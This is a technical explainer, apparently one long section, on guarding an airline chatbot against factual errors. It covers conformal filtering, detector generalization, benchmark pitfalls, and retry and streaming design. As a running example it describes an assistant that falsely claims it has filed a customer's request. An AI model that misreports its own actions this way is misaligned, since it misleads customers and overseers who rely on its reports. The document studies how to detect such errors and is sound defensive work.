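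Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the results averaged close to the target, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Each split used only 25 answers to set the threshold and 25 to test it.

The method can also meet its target by deleting every claim, because an empty reply counts as correct. If the filter empties 30% of replies and 10% of all replies still contain a false claim, then about 14% of the non-empty replies are wrong. This 14% is the selective risk, and it is the error rate a customer would care about. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore count how many outputs keep at least one claim and check whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. They found that strict targets often left replies empty or useless. Filtering also can't repair a reply, since it only deletes claims.

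Better scores reduce the number of true claims the filter removes. If every false claim scored below every true one, the filter would rarely have to remove a true claim. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, trained a weighted combination of four existing scores to keep as many claims as possible after calibration. On medical questions with a 90% target, the combination kept 39% of GPT-3.5's claims, compared with 24% for the score based on repeated samples, but still removed most of the answer.

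A small model can produce a good score. When Chen and colleagues gave the scorer a reference text, a small entailment classifier did as well as or better than language models prompted for their confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Cherian and colleagues also let the target level vary by question. When GPT-3.5 was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering at a 90% level removed almost all of its short answer, while filtering at 63% kept nearly all of it. Their method picks a level for each question that should keep at least 70% of the claims, then reports that level with the answer. On the medical questions, the levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the answers were right. An answer counted as right if GPT-3.5 found every claim supported by a reference answer, though another model had written many of those references. An airline could send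 a reply to an employee when its reported level falls below, say, 80%.

### What an average leaves out

A guarantee on the average error rate can hold even when the rate for one subject is very high. Suppose 90% of the airline's questions are about refunds and 10% are about baggage. If 6% of the filtered refund replies and 46% of the filtered baggage replies contain a false claim, the overall rate is 10% and the guarantee holds.

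Cherian and colleagues found a milder version of this in GPT-3.5's biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. They allowed each biography up to three false claims and grouped the people by page views. With one threshold for everyone, the failure rate varied with popularity. Their group-wise method brought the rate close to the target in every group by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

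The simplest group-wise method calibrates a separate threshold for each group, which would take 99 graded drafts about refunds and another 99 about baggage. Cherian and colleagues instead fit one formula that sets the threshold from features of the question and the answer, so groups can overlap. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also makes the threshold depend on such features, and reports more reliable results for subgroups.

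Dividing the groups more finely doesn't lead to a guarantee for each individual answer. Without assumptions about the distribution, a method could only give that guarantee by keeping every option or deleting every claim, which would make it useless. Someone also has to choose the groups in advance, using features available to the guardrail, so the airline can make a group for baggage questions but not for an error that nobody has thought of.

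If the 99 calibration drafts are a random sample of what the assistant writes in use, at most 10% of filtered replies will contain a false claim on average, including kinds of false claim that don't appear in the calibration set. Checking against a list of known errors can't guarantee that. But suppose one reply in 200 falsely claims that the assistant has filed the customer's request, and all five further samples repeat the claim. The filter will pass it every time, and the overall error rate can still stay below 10%.

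The airline could instead limit misses directly. It would collect 99 drafts it knows are wrong, score them with a detector that gives higher scores to more doubtful drafts, and flag every future draft that scores at least as high as the tenth lowest. A new wrong draft would then have at most a 10% chance of getting through, provided it came from the same mix of errors as the 99. If testers found those 99 by looking for wrong deadlines, the limit applies only to wrong deadlines. This method also doesn't limit false alarms, so the airline might have to block most of its correct drafts to keep misses within the limit.

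### When use stops resembling calibration

Even a change in a model's settings can break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the questions and the trained models the same and changed only the temperature and the numerical precision, which companies often lower to save memory. It tested eight small models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro with a 90% target. When the settings matched those used for calibration, the set of answers contained the right one 90.2% of the time. When the models were calibrated under the 11 other combinations of settings, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

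Temperature can do this because it changes the probabilities used to compute the scores. Suppose a question has two options and the model's raw score for the right one is 2 points lower than for the wrong one. At a temperature of 2, the right option has a probability of 27% and a conformal score of 0.73. At 0.5, its probability is 1.8% and its conformal score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.75 chosen at the higher temperature would keep the right answer at that temperature but drop it at the lower one.

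The damage varied by model and benchmark, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious, so no fixed correction would work. If the airline knows its settings, it can calibrate under them. If its supplier may change them, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately under every plausible combination and using the most cautious threshold. The guarantee then holds as long as the real settings are among those the airline tried. This makes the sets of answers larger, so the assistant would have to ask the customer or an employee more often.

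Changes in the content of the claims are harder to prepare for. Chen and colleagues used claims written by GPT-4 to set thresholds, then filtered the output of smaller open models. The share of fully correct replies could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. In another test, they replaced some true claims in each reply with false ones designed to sound like the model's own, and the share of correct replies fell sharply.

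Adding enough planted errors to the calibration set as well restored the target. When 25% of the claims were replaced in use, replacing 10% in calibration was not enough, but replacing 25% or more was. Many more replies then ended up empty, because the scores couldn't separate the planted errors from true claims, and the higher threshold needed to remove the errors also removed true claims. The airline would also have to know roughly how many such errors to expect and what they would look like.

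### Reweighting the calibration set

Suppose 90 of the airline's 100 calibration cases are about refunds and 10 are about baggage, but during a strike the questions are split evenly between the two. The airline can weight each calibration case by its subject's share of questions during the strike divided by its share of the calibration cases. Each refund case then counts as 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each baggage case as 0.5/0.1, or 5.

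This restores the guarantee if only the mix of questions has changed and the assistant is as likely as before to answer any given question correctly. It doesn't help if the strike also brings new refund rules that the assistant doesn't know.

Real questions don't come sorted by subject. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns each question into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then trains a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. A calibration question gets a high weight if the classifier could easily mistake it for a new one. The method needs a batch of new questions but not their answers, so the airline could use it once enough customers had written in about the strike.

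Lin and colleagues calibrated 16 open models on one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For several models, the ordinary method missed its 90% target on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised the typical success rate for every model and helped most where the ordinary method had done worst, but it made the sets of answers moderately larger.

Weighting also uses up calibration data. A standard measure of how many equally weighted cases a weighted set is worth is

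(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

For the airline's 100 cases this is 100²/278, or 36. Lin and colleagues add a safety margin by counting one extra case as a failure and giving it the largest weight in the set. Here that case makes up 5/105, or 4.8%, of the total weight, so it uses up almost half of the tolerated 10%.

Their proof guarantees the target minus a gap that depends on how differently the scores behave in the old and new subjects. The airline can't measure that gap without grading new answers. If wrong answers about baggage look much more confident than wrong answers about refunds, weighting by the similarity of the questions won't reveal the difference.

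### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

The airline can also keep adjusting the threshold as customers react. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) starts with 1,000 thresholds and gives each a weight. For every question, the system draws a threshold at random according to the weights, answers if its confidence score reaches that threshold, and otherwise abstains. A thumbs-down reduces the weights of all thresholds that would have allowed the answer. Abstaining also carries a penalty, so the system doesn't learn to always abstain.

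One reaction can update many thresholds. If an answer with a confidence of 0.7 went out and was wrong, every threshold up to 0.7 would have let it through, so the system can penalize them all. It learns much faster this way than by updating only the threshold it drew.

The guarantee does not require exchangeability and holds even if an opponent picks the questions after studying the system's past decisions. However, it limits errors only over the whole stream and in the long run. With 95% confidence, Lee and colleagues' formula limits the excess over the error allowance to about 10 errors per 100 questions after 15,000 questions, and about 1 per 100 after 1.5 million. The system did better than this limit in a simulated conversation with GPT-5.4 and a 10% target. After 15,000 questions, about 11% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 19% without abstention.

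Lee and colleagues tested mixtures of an easy and a hard set of questions. Across the mixtures, the error rate was 5% to 7% on the easy set and 16% to 21% on the hard one, another difference that the average did not show. With a 10% target and a steady stream in which 80% of the questions were hard, 13.8% of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong after 60,000 questions. After a move to medical questions, the error rate stayed near the target, but the system abstained more often.

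All of this relies on feedback that reflects whether the answer was right. In most of the experiments, the feedback came from a small model that was given the correct answer, and its grades matched those of human graders about 92% of the time. The airline's customers don't have the correct answer, so a customer who reads that she can claim a refund within 90 days after travel will probably be pleased and give it a thumbs-up, which pushes the threshold in the wrong direction. The airline may learn of the error only when she returns from her trip and asks for the refund.

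## How detectors do on errors unlike those they were built on

A detector that caught last year's wrong refund deadlines may do badly on this year's errors. To find out, a developer has to keep some errors out of the detector's training data and test the detector on them.

### A fair test for each grade

To measure performance on new instances, the airline can train the detector on drafts answering 800 refund questions and test it on drafts answering 200 others. It should split the data by question rather than by draft, because otherwise near-copies of one wrong answer could appear in both the training and test sets.

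To check how a detector does in new settings, the airline can train it on refunds and test it on baggage, or train it on drafts from one model and test it on drafts from another. To check how it does on new kinds of error, the airline can remove every false claim of a completed action from the training data and measure how many such claims the detector catches. Even this second test is easier than real use, because the airline can only hold out kinds of error it has already recorded.

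Many published scores come from randomly splitting one benchmark into training and test sets. Both sets then contain the same subjects, models and kinds of error in about the same proportions, so the split tests detectors only on new instances.

Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, show that a detector's high score on one benchmark can be a poor guide to its performance on other data. They trained a classifier on HaluEval, a benchmark of question answering, dialogue and summaries for which ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers on request. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.977 on a random 15% of the same benchmark.

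Chundru and Biswas then removed the source texts and tested the detector again. On question answering, its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the detector hardly needed the sources for that task. They suggest that many of the wrong answers contained implausible names or numbers, but the detector may also have learned how ChatGPT writes when asked to be wrong. On summaries, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.73, so the sources did matter there.

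On SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with research abstracts, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.515. It flagged nearly all of the 106 test claims, and its accuracy was 34.9%, the same as if it had flagged every one. A different classifier, pretrained on biomedical papers and then trained on 484 SciFact claims, had an AUROC of 0.81.

### Sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets

OpenHalDet, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The tasks include question answering, summarization, mathematics, code and requests to other software. The main tests used two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and a few others used a Llama model with 70 billion.

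The middle column below gives a range of averages, from lowest to highest. Each average covers all the detectors at one level of access, for one type of task and one of the four main models.

| What the detector can use | Average AUROC, lowest to highest | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.55–0.74 | 0.82 |
| Token probabilities | 0.54–0.76 | 0.83 |
| Internal states | 0.57–0.75 | 0.93 |

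Access to internal states raised the best result but barely changed the averages. The best result, 0.93, came from a probe called SAPLMA on Llama 3.1 8B's requests to other software, but the same probe scored 0.67 on that model's summaries. Another probe, PRISM, scored 0.80 on answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from retrieved documents, and 0.62 when the smaller Llama 3.2 3B wrote them. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector's performance depends on the task and the model, and that more access doesn't guarantee better detection. An airline would therefore need to test detectors on drafts from its own assistant.

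OpenHalDet splits each dataset at random, so a trained detector's training data always includes other examples from the dataset it is tested on. The benchmark shows how much results vary between tasks, but not whether a detector trained on one task works on another.

### New questions and new models

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect fabrications in Arabic answers. Detectors could have at most 13 billion parameters and were not allowed to search for evidence. In one part, the test questions were new, but the five models that answered them also appeared in the training data. In another, both the questions and the two models that answered them were new.

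The best AUROC was 0.772 in the first part, which used new questions, and 0.767 in the second, which used new questions and new models. Different teams won the two parts, so comparing the winners understates the effect of a new model. Of the seven teams and four baseline systems that took part in both, nine scored lower on the new models. The average drop was 0.027. The second part had only 412 test answers, so small differences could be due to chance.

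A change in the questions seems to have lowered scores more. REGLAT, the team that won on new questions, scored 0.941 on the development set but only 0.772 on the test set. The development set mixed two collections of questions, while the test set used only the harder one, whose creators had picked questions that consistently made models fabricate. A mixed set can also inflate scores, because if one collection contains more wrong answers than the other, a detector can gain points just by recognizing which collection an answer belongs to.

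### Probes on new subjects and tasks

Probes produced some of the best results in OpenHalDet, but they have long had trouble with new tasks. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) found that probes trained on one task, such as summarizing news, generalized poorly to another, such as dialogue. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2024) found that most probes beat chance on new tasks but rarely beat a method that used only the model's token scores, which suggests that little carried over beyond the model's ordinary uncertainty.

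Later work mostly agrees. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on different tasks relied on largely different features, and combining several probes didn't solve the problem. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested detectors that read individual neurons across six subjects and five models. Their average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on other subjects.

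*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) suggests a geometric reason. Take the average hidden state for a dataset's wrong answers and subtract the average for its right ones. The result is a direction, d, and a simple probe scores an answer by how far its hidden state lies along d. For datasets A and B,

cos = (d_A · d_B) / (|d_A| × |d_B|)

The cosine between the directions of two probes, one built on dataset A and one on dataset B, is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. When the probe built on A scores answers from B, the gap between its average scores for wrong and right answers is the cosine times the gap for the probe built on B. The highest cosine between any two datasets was 0.154, so at most about 15% of the gap would remain. Within a single dataset, the direction was largely the same for different categories of question.

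Some detectors transfer better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful from failed states in step-by-step reasoning. Across 25 tasks, a probe trained on one task beat chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs. For a Llama model, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. These scores show transfer but are weak for a guardrail. In *HACK* (2025), probes lost less than 5% when only the prompt style changed and the trivia questions came from the same dataset. The stronger probe from Obeso and colleagues also transferred to mathematics, perhaps partly because its training data covered several subjects.

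Training a detector on the same type of task doesn't guarantee that it will transfer either. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, a benchmark of text based on supplied documents, and tested them on HaluEval. Depending on the model that read the text, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The probes did worst on summaries even though RAGTruth contains summaries and no dialogue. So even if baggage questions closely resemble refund questions, the airline should test its detector on baggage drafts before relying on it for them.

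### Constructed and natural errors

Researchers often plant errors in correct text because natural ones are rare, unpredictable and expensive to label, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains. Planted errors need no separate labelling because the researcher already knows exactly which words are wrong. Belikova and Rykov also describe an intermediate method, in which researchers make genuine errors more likely, for instance by withholding a document the model needs.

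Crude planted errors can make a detector look far better than it is. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that measure how similar an answer is in meaning to its source. The detectors flagged no correct answers when the wrong answers came from swapping answers between questions, but they flagged every correct answer on HaluEval, whose wrong answers stay on topic. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers on request, so the experiment compares crude planted errors with subtle ones, although the paper calls HaluEval's errors "real".

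CH-Wang and colleagues compared errors that Llama 2 13B made by itself with errors that people or software had created by editing. Some edits changed the source instead of the answer. In one case, the edited source called Elvis one of the least well-known musicians of the 20th century, while the answer called him one of the most famous. Probes trained on errors created by editing generalized poorly to the model's own errors.

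The same gap appears in detectors for software that restores damaged images. A detector in *HalluGen* (2025), trained only on planted errors, had an AUROC of 0.91 on planted errors that contradicted the damaged image and 0.77 on those consistent with it. On the output of real restoration models, it scored 0.73.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had more success by using a language model to plant false claims in peer reviews of scientific papers and training a detector on the result. Experts had found 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews from another conference, and the detector caught all 20. Several ready-made fact-checking tools did no better than chance on whole reviews with planted errors.

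Catching 20 out of 20 errors is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%. The detector had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, it raised about 250 false alarms, and only 7% of its flags were right. People wrote the real reviews, so the test doesn't measure how well the detector would find a language model's natural errors.

### Kinds of error that detectors miss

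An average score can also hide a kind of error that a detector mostly misses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted two models' wrong answers by asking each question in many ways. If some rewording, instruction or sampling setting produced the right answer, the model had the knowledge but used it unreliably. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation. They counted "I don't know" answers separately.

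They then tested seven detectors based on uncertainty. When the instructions used for sorting didn't mention "I don't know", 36% of the questions the models got wrong were confabulations, and the detectors missed 34% of these on average. When one instruction invited the models to admit doubt, only 4% were confabulations, but the detectors missed half of them on average. Individual detectors varied widely around these averages.

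The detectors gave their highest average scores to cases in which the model's answer expressed doubt. A benchmark that counts "I don't know" as a fabrication therefore gives a detector credit for flagging doubt that the customer can already see. As models learn to express doubt more often, this part of the score will become less informative about confident errors.

Different detectors suit different causes of error, but Tong and colleagues assigned causes only after the fact and don't intend them for choosing a detector in advance. A guardrail would have to run several detectors on each draft, because no one knows beforehand which kind of error the draft contains.

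To test a detector on new kinds of error, a developer would have to leave a whole category out of training. None of these averages comes from such a test. HalluPeer sorts errors into nine broad categories, such as wrong numbers and overgeneralizations, so a developer could use its data to train a detector on eight and test it on the ninth.

### Why scores from different benchmarks can't be compared

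A detector that scores 0.6 on one benchmark may still be better than a detector that scores 0.9 on another. Belikova and Rykov point out that benchmarks differ in what they count as a fabrication, where the errors come from, how much text gets a single label and how they calculate the score.

The same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark labels characters, words, entities or sentences. Suppose a detector marks "90 days" in the airline's wrong draft, while a human annotator marked "within 90 days after travel". The detector found 7 of the 27 characters and marked nothing else, so its character-level F1 score is 0.41. If the benchmark labels whole sentences, the detector picked the right one and scores 1. If the benchmark requires exact boundaries, the detector scores 0.

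People don't agree on the boundaries either. Belikova and Rykov took a benchmark with several annotators per text and scored each annotator against the majority of the others. The average score was 0.65 when measured character by character, but 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly. A detector with an exact-match score of 0.3 might therefore be about as good as a person.

### Wrong labels

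A benchmark's labels can also be wrong. OpenHalDet used GPT-4o-mini to label every answer, which made 17 datasets affordable but added that model's mistakes. Suppose a fraction a of the answers labelled wrong are really right, a fraction b of those labelled right are really wrong, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

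If a and b are both 10%, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 0.90, and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74. A trained detector can exceed 0.90 by learning to reproduce the labeller's mistakes.

Human annotators also disagree about which answers contain errors. CH-Wang and colleagues found only moderate agreement, at 0.39 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they used the majority label from three annotators per answer.

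Grading against an answer key can also be too lenient. In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 6,292 solutions in which language models had turned business problems, such as planning deliveries, into mathematics and code. For some models, up to 31% of the solutions that gave the right final number still had a structural fault, such as a rule the model had weakened. An automatic comparison with the key would have labelled all of these correct.

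### AUROC and low false-alarm rates

Even an accurate AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a guardrail uses only one. Correct outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones, so that threshold has to keep false alarms rare. The table shows how many errors a detector would catch if its scores for correct and wrong outputs followed two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Errors caught at 10% false alarms | Errors caught at 1% false alarms |
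|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 95% | 72% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.77 | 41% | 10% |
| 0.56 | 14% | 2% |

The 70% in the second row matches what Obeso and colleagues measured for their stronger probe. The third row corresponds to the best results in HalluScoring, and the last row corresponds to the neuron-based detectors' results on new subjects.

Real scores needn't follow bell curves, and two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose one detector scores half of all errors higher than any correct draft and scores the rest no differently from correct drafts. Its AUROC is 0.75, and it catches half of all errors with no false alarms. A detector with the same AUROC but bell-shaped scores catches about 9% of errors at a 1% false-alarm rate. Before buying a detector, the airline should ask what share of errors it catches at the false-alarm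 rate the airline can accept.

A new subject can also shift all of a detector's scores up or down. This doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank, but a threshold set on refund drafts could flag every baggage draft or none.

### What labelled errors make possible

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in an idealized model, a detector usually cannot learn to identify errors from correct statements alone. This matters because correct statements are plentiful, while labelled errors are expensive.

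In their setup, a "language" is the set of all statements that are true in one possible world. The detector has a list of possible worlds and can check whether a given statement is true in a given world, but it isn't told which world is real. It can also check whether the language model can produce a given statement. It receives the true statements of the real world one at a time, in any order, and each eventually appears. After each one, it must judge whether the language model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if, from some point on, its verdict is always right.

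Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can always succeed exactly when the real world can be identified from true statements alone. One half of the proof uses a detector to find the real world, by treating each possible world as if it were the language model's output. A world is ruled out when a true statement appears that it lacks, or when the detector eventually flags it for containing a false one. The real world passes both checks. Few collections of possible worlds allow this kind of identification, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which ones do.

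A detector can fail even on a simple collection of possible worlds. Suppose an airline has an endless list of flights. In world 1 only flight 1 is refundable, in world 2 only flights 1 and 2 are, and so on, and in one further world every flight is refundable. The assistant calls every flight refundable. If the detector keeps seeing only "flight 1 is refundable", it must eventually conclude that the assistant makes errors, or it would fail in world 1. Then "flight 2 is refundable" appears and repeats until the detector reaches the same verdict again. If this continues through the whole list, every flight is refundable and the assistant is right, but the detector has called it wrong infinitely often.

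(The example in the paper, in which each world contains the multiples of one whole number, doesn't have this problem. The smallest number in the sequence eventually identifies the world.)

Labelled errors make detection possible for every such collection. The detector now receives all statements, true and false, each with a correct label, and checks whether the language model can produce each false one. It reports that the model makes no errors until it finds a false statement the model can produce, and from then on it reports that the model makes errors.

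This method amounts to a growing list of known errors, and it learns nothing about errors that aren't on the list. It works only under the assumption that every false statement eventually gets a label, which rules out errors that nobody ever labels. The detector is eventually always right, but the proof doesn't limit how long this takes, and the detector can't determine when it has happened. It also judges the language model as a whole, while a guardrail has to judge each draft. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

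The impossibility result rules out a detector that is eventually right in every possible world, but like the theorem on decidable policies, it sets no minimum error rate in practice. A detector that has seen no labelled errors, such as semantic entropy, can still catch many errors.

The theorem gives the airline a reason to collect labelled errors, but training a detector on wrong deadlines doesn't guarantee that it will catch false claims to have filed a request. That depends on how much the two kinds of error have in common, and the transfer experiments suggest they often share little. A check against the booking system doesn't require the errors to be similar.

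## Running guardrails together in deployment

No single detector is likely to catch all wrong deadlines, bad sums and false claims to have filed a request, so the airline has to run several checks on each draft. It also has to decide what order to run them in, what to do when one flags a draft, and what the customer sees in the meantime.

### The order of the checks

Exact checks should usually come first because they are quick and use little compute. Code can recalculate a refund and look up a booking in a few milliseconds. A small entailment classifier can then compare the draft's claims with the policy page, and a large model can recheck the claims where an error would be expensive.

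The airline could have the cheap checker, Jev, check all 3 million of its daily claims and have GPT-6 Astra recheck only the tenth that promise money. At the prices Do Rosario and Atef paid, this would cost about $2,800 a day, roughly a tenth of the price of using Astra for everything. The airline should pick that tenth by subject rather than by Jev's verdict. If Astra rechecks only the claims Jev flagged, it can clear false alarms, but the errors Jev missed will still reach customers.

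Every added check adds false alarms. Four independent checks that each flag 2% of correct drafts will together flag almost 8%. The combined checks may also catch fewer errors than expected, because they often miss the same ones.

Some drafts need no factual check. The first model in vLLM's HaluGate takes about 12 milliseconds to sort a question as factual or non-factual, and the later stages typically take 64 milliseconds. If 35% of questions are non-factual, as the project reports for production use, skipping the later stages for those questions lowers the average time from 64 milliseconds to 54. When there are 16,000 tokens of evidence to read, it saves about 120 milliseconds. The sorting model classified 96.4% of its validation prompts correctly, but any factual question it misclassifies goes unchecked.

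Later checks also need the information that earlier stages collected. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, built a pipeline around a small language model, with stages that screen the request, choose how to handle it, retrieve evidence and check the answer. In one experiment, they kept every stage running but withheld the retrieved passages from the last check. On 200 questions, the share of correct decisions about whether to release an answer fell from 96% to 69.5%. Most of the additional errors were false alarms, with the system blocking 34% of answers instead of 5.5%. The answers it released were about as faithful to the evidence as before.

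### What happens after a flag

The airline can set an action in advance for each kind of flag:

| What the check found | Action |
|---|---|
| A refund total that doesn't match the booking | Code inserts the recalculated total |
| A minor claim without support | Remove the claim and check the reply again |
| A deadline that contradicts the policy page | Regenerate with the right passage in the prompt |
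| A claim to have filed a request, with no record of one | Pass the case to an employee |
| No evidence either way on a question about money | Abstain and offer an employee |

The guardrail has to check the reply again after removing a claim because the remaining text can be misleading without it. If the guardrail wrongly removes the second half of "you can get a refund, but you must ask before departure", the customer may expect a refund after departure, which the airline won't give.

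HaluGate offers four actions: block the answer, add a warning to its text, attach a warning that other software can read, or only log the problem. The last two change nothing for the customer unless something else acts on them. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of not acting on rejections, though with harmful requests instead of factual errors. The system intercepted 81.5% of harmful requests when a rejection by the first stage stopped the request, and 54% when it recorded the same rejections but let the requests continue.

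### Retrying on a hard question

Regenerating a flagged answer may produce a right one, but the answer that eventually passes can still be more likely wrong than right. Suppose the assistant gets a hard question wrong in 90% of samples, and the detector misses 20% of wrong answers and flags 5% of right ones. Out of 1,000 samples, 900 are wrong and 180 of those pass, while 100 are right and 95 of those pass. So 180 of the 275 answers that pass, or 65%, are wrong. That share stays the same however often the system retries, because each new sample has the same odds.

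Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula. Let a be the probability that a sample is right and passes, and s the probability that a sample passes, right or wrong. A system that stops after N attempts sends a right answer with probability

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of passed answers that are right, and retries cannot raise the result above it. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes. Here a is 0.095 and s is 0.275.

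| Attempts allowed | Right answer sent | Wrong answer sent | No answer sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 18% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 21% | 41% | 38% |
| 10 | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| No limit | 35% | 65% | 0% |

Retrying mostly turns abstentions into wrong answers.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that the detector's verdicts on them are too, which may not hold. If the assistant's only wrong answer to the question is "90 days", a detector that always gives the same text the same verdict will either flag it every time or pass it every time. In the first case, retries eventually produce the right answer. In the second, about 90% of passed answers are wrong. The airline can't tell which case it is in without knowing the right answer.

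With a loss of L for a wrong answer and a gain of 1 for a right one, retrying is worthwhile only if more than L / (1 + L) of the passed answers are right. This is the same cutoff as for a single answer, and it doesn't depend on the number of attempts. On this question only 35% of passed answers are right, so the assistant should abstain at once even if L is only 1. For fewer than 5% of passed answers to be wrong, the detector would have to miss less than about 0.6% of all wrong answers.

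A guardrail can't identify hard questions in advance, but a flagged answer is evidence that the question is hard. Suppose 10% of questions are as hard as this one, and the assistant is wrong in 10% of samples on the rest. Then 4% of answers that pass on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 13% on the second and 36% on the third, because most of the questions still unanswered by then are hard. For a question about the airport lounge, where the cutoff for sending an answer is a 50% chance that it's correct, an answer that passes on the third attempt is still worth sending, but one that passes on the fourth isn't. For refunds, where the cutoff is 97.5%, even an answer that passes on the first attempt isn't reliable enough, so the airline needs a better check.

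Real questions vary widely in difficulty. In data that Iyengar analyzed, a small Llama model solved the average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same effect in programming. The system kept the first program that passed a standard set of tests, and the researchers then checked that program with a much more thorough set. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computing was free, and it could be zero for a weak model with heavily penalized errors. The models are old, but better ones only change the point at which retrying stops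 helping.

Retrying makes more sense if something changes between attempts. If the first prompt lacked the right policy passage and adding it cuts the error rate from 90% to 10%, about 2% of the answers that pass will be wrong.

### Delay and streaming

Retries are also slow. The hard question above needs 3.6 attempts on average before an answer passes, which adds up to 36 seconds if each attempt takes ten seconds. Checks are faster, especially if those that don't depend on each other run in parallel, because the customer then waits only for the slowest one.

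*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber runs in production. It screens requests and replies for policy breaches and for subjects outside the assistant's job, but not for factual errors. A language model reads the text and produces a single token, either allow or block. In load tests on one processor, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% finished within about 61, not counting network delays. Uber reports that in production the guardrail blocks under 1% of legitimate messages and allows under 2% of those it should block. These figures would be hard to match with a guardrail for facts, which also has to find and read evidence.

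Chat software usually streams a reply, showing it while the model is still writing. The customer may then read "within 90 days after travel" before any check has finished. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to handle this. The default, synchronous mode holds back each chunk of text until the guardrail has checked it, which adds some delay. The asynchronous mode sends each chunk without waiting for the check.

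Holding back one chunk at a time only partly solves the problem for factual errors. A chunk that ends at "You can claim a refund" contains nothing false, and one that ends at "within 90 days" may be ambiguous. Whole sentences are safer units, but even a correct sentence can mislead if the next one was supposed to qualify it. The guardrail also can't regenerate a reply unnoticed once the customer has read half of it. The airline could stream replies about the lounge and hold back any reply about money until all checks are done. It should never start a payment while a check is still running.

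### When the guardrail itself fails

A check can time out, lose its connection to the booking system or receive a text too long to process. The guardrail then has to either pass the draft unchecked, which engineers call failing open, or block it, which they call failing closed. Failing closed suits refunds because they can wait a day. For a question about the lounge, the airline may prefer to fail open and add a warning.

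Short outages let through few errors compared with those a working detector misses. If the guardrail fails open on 0.1% of a million outputs a day, 1,000 go out unchecked. At an error rate of 2%, about 20 of those are wrong, while a working detector that misses 20% of errors would pass about 4,000 a day.

But failures cluster when traffic is heavy. In Uber's tests, 99% of checks finished within 77 milliseconds at 5 requests a second, and within 104 milliseconds at 50 requests a second. With a time limit of 100 milliseconds, a guardrail that fails open would skip more than 1% of its checks at the higher load. For the airline, the busiest hours may well come during a strike, when the questions are least familiar. Length limits can have a similar bias. Uber rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed 4,096 tokens, and for an airline those might include prompts from customers who paste in a long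 email exchange about a complicated booking.

### A drug-safety system taken apart

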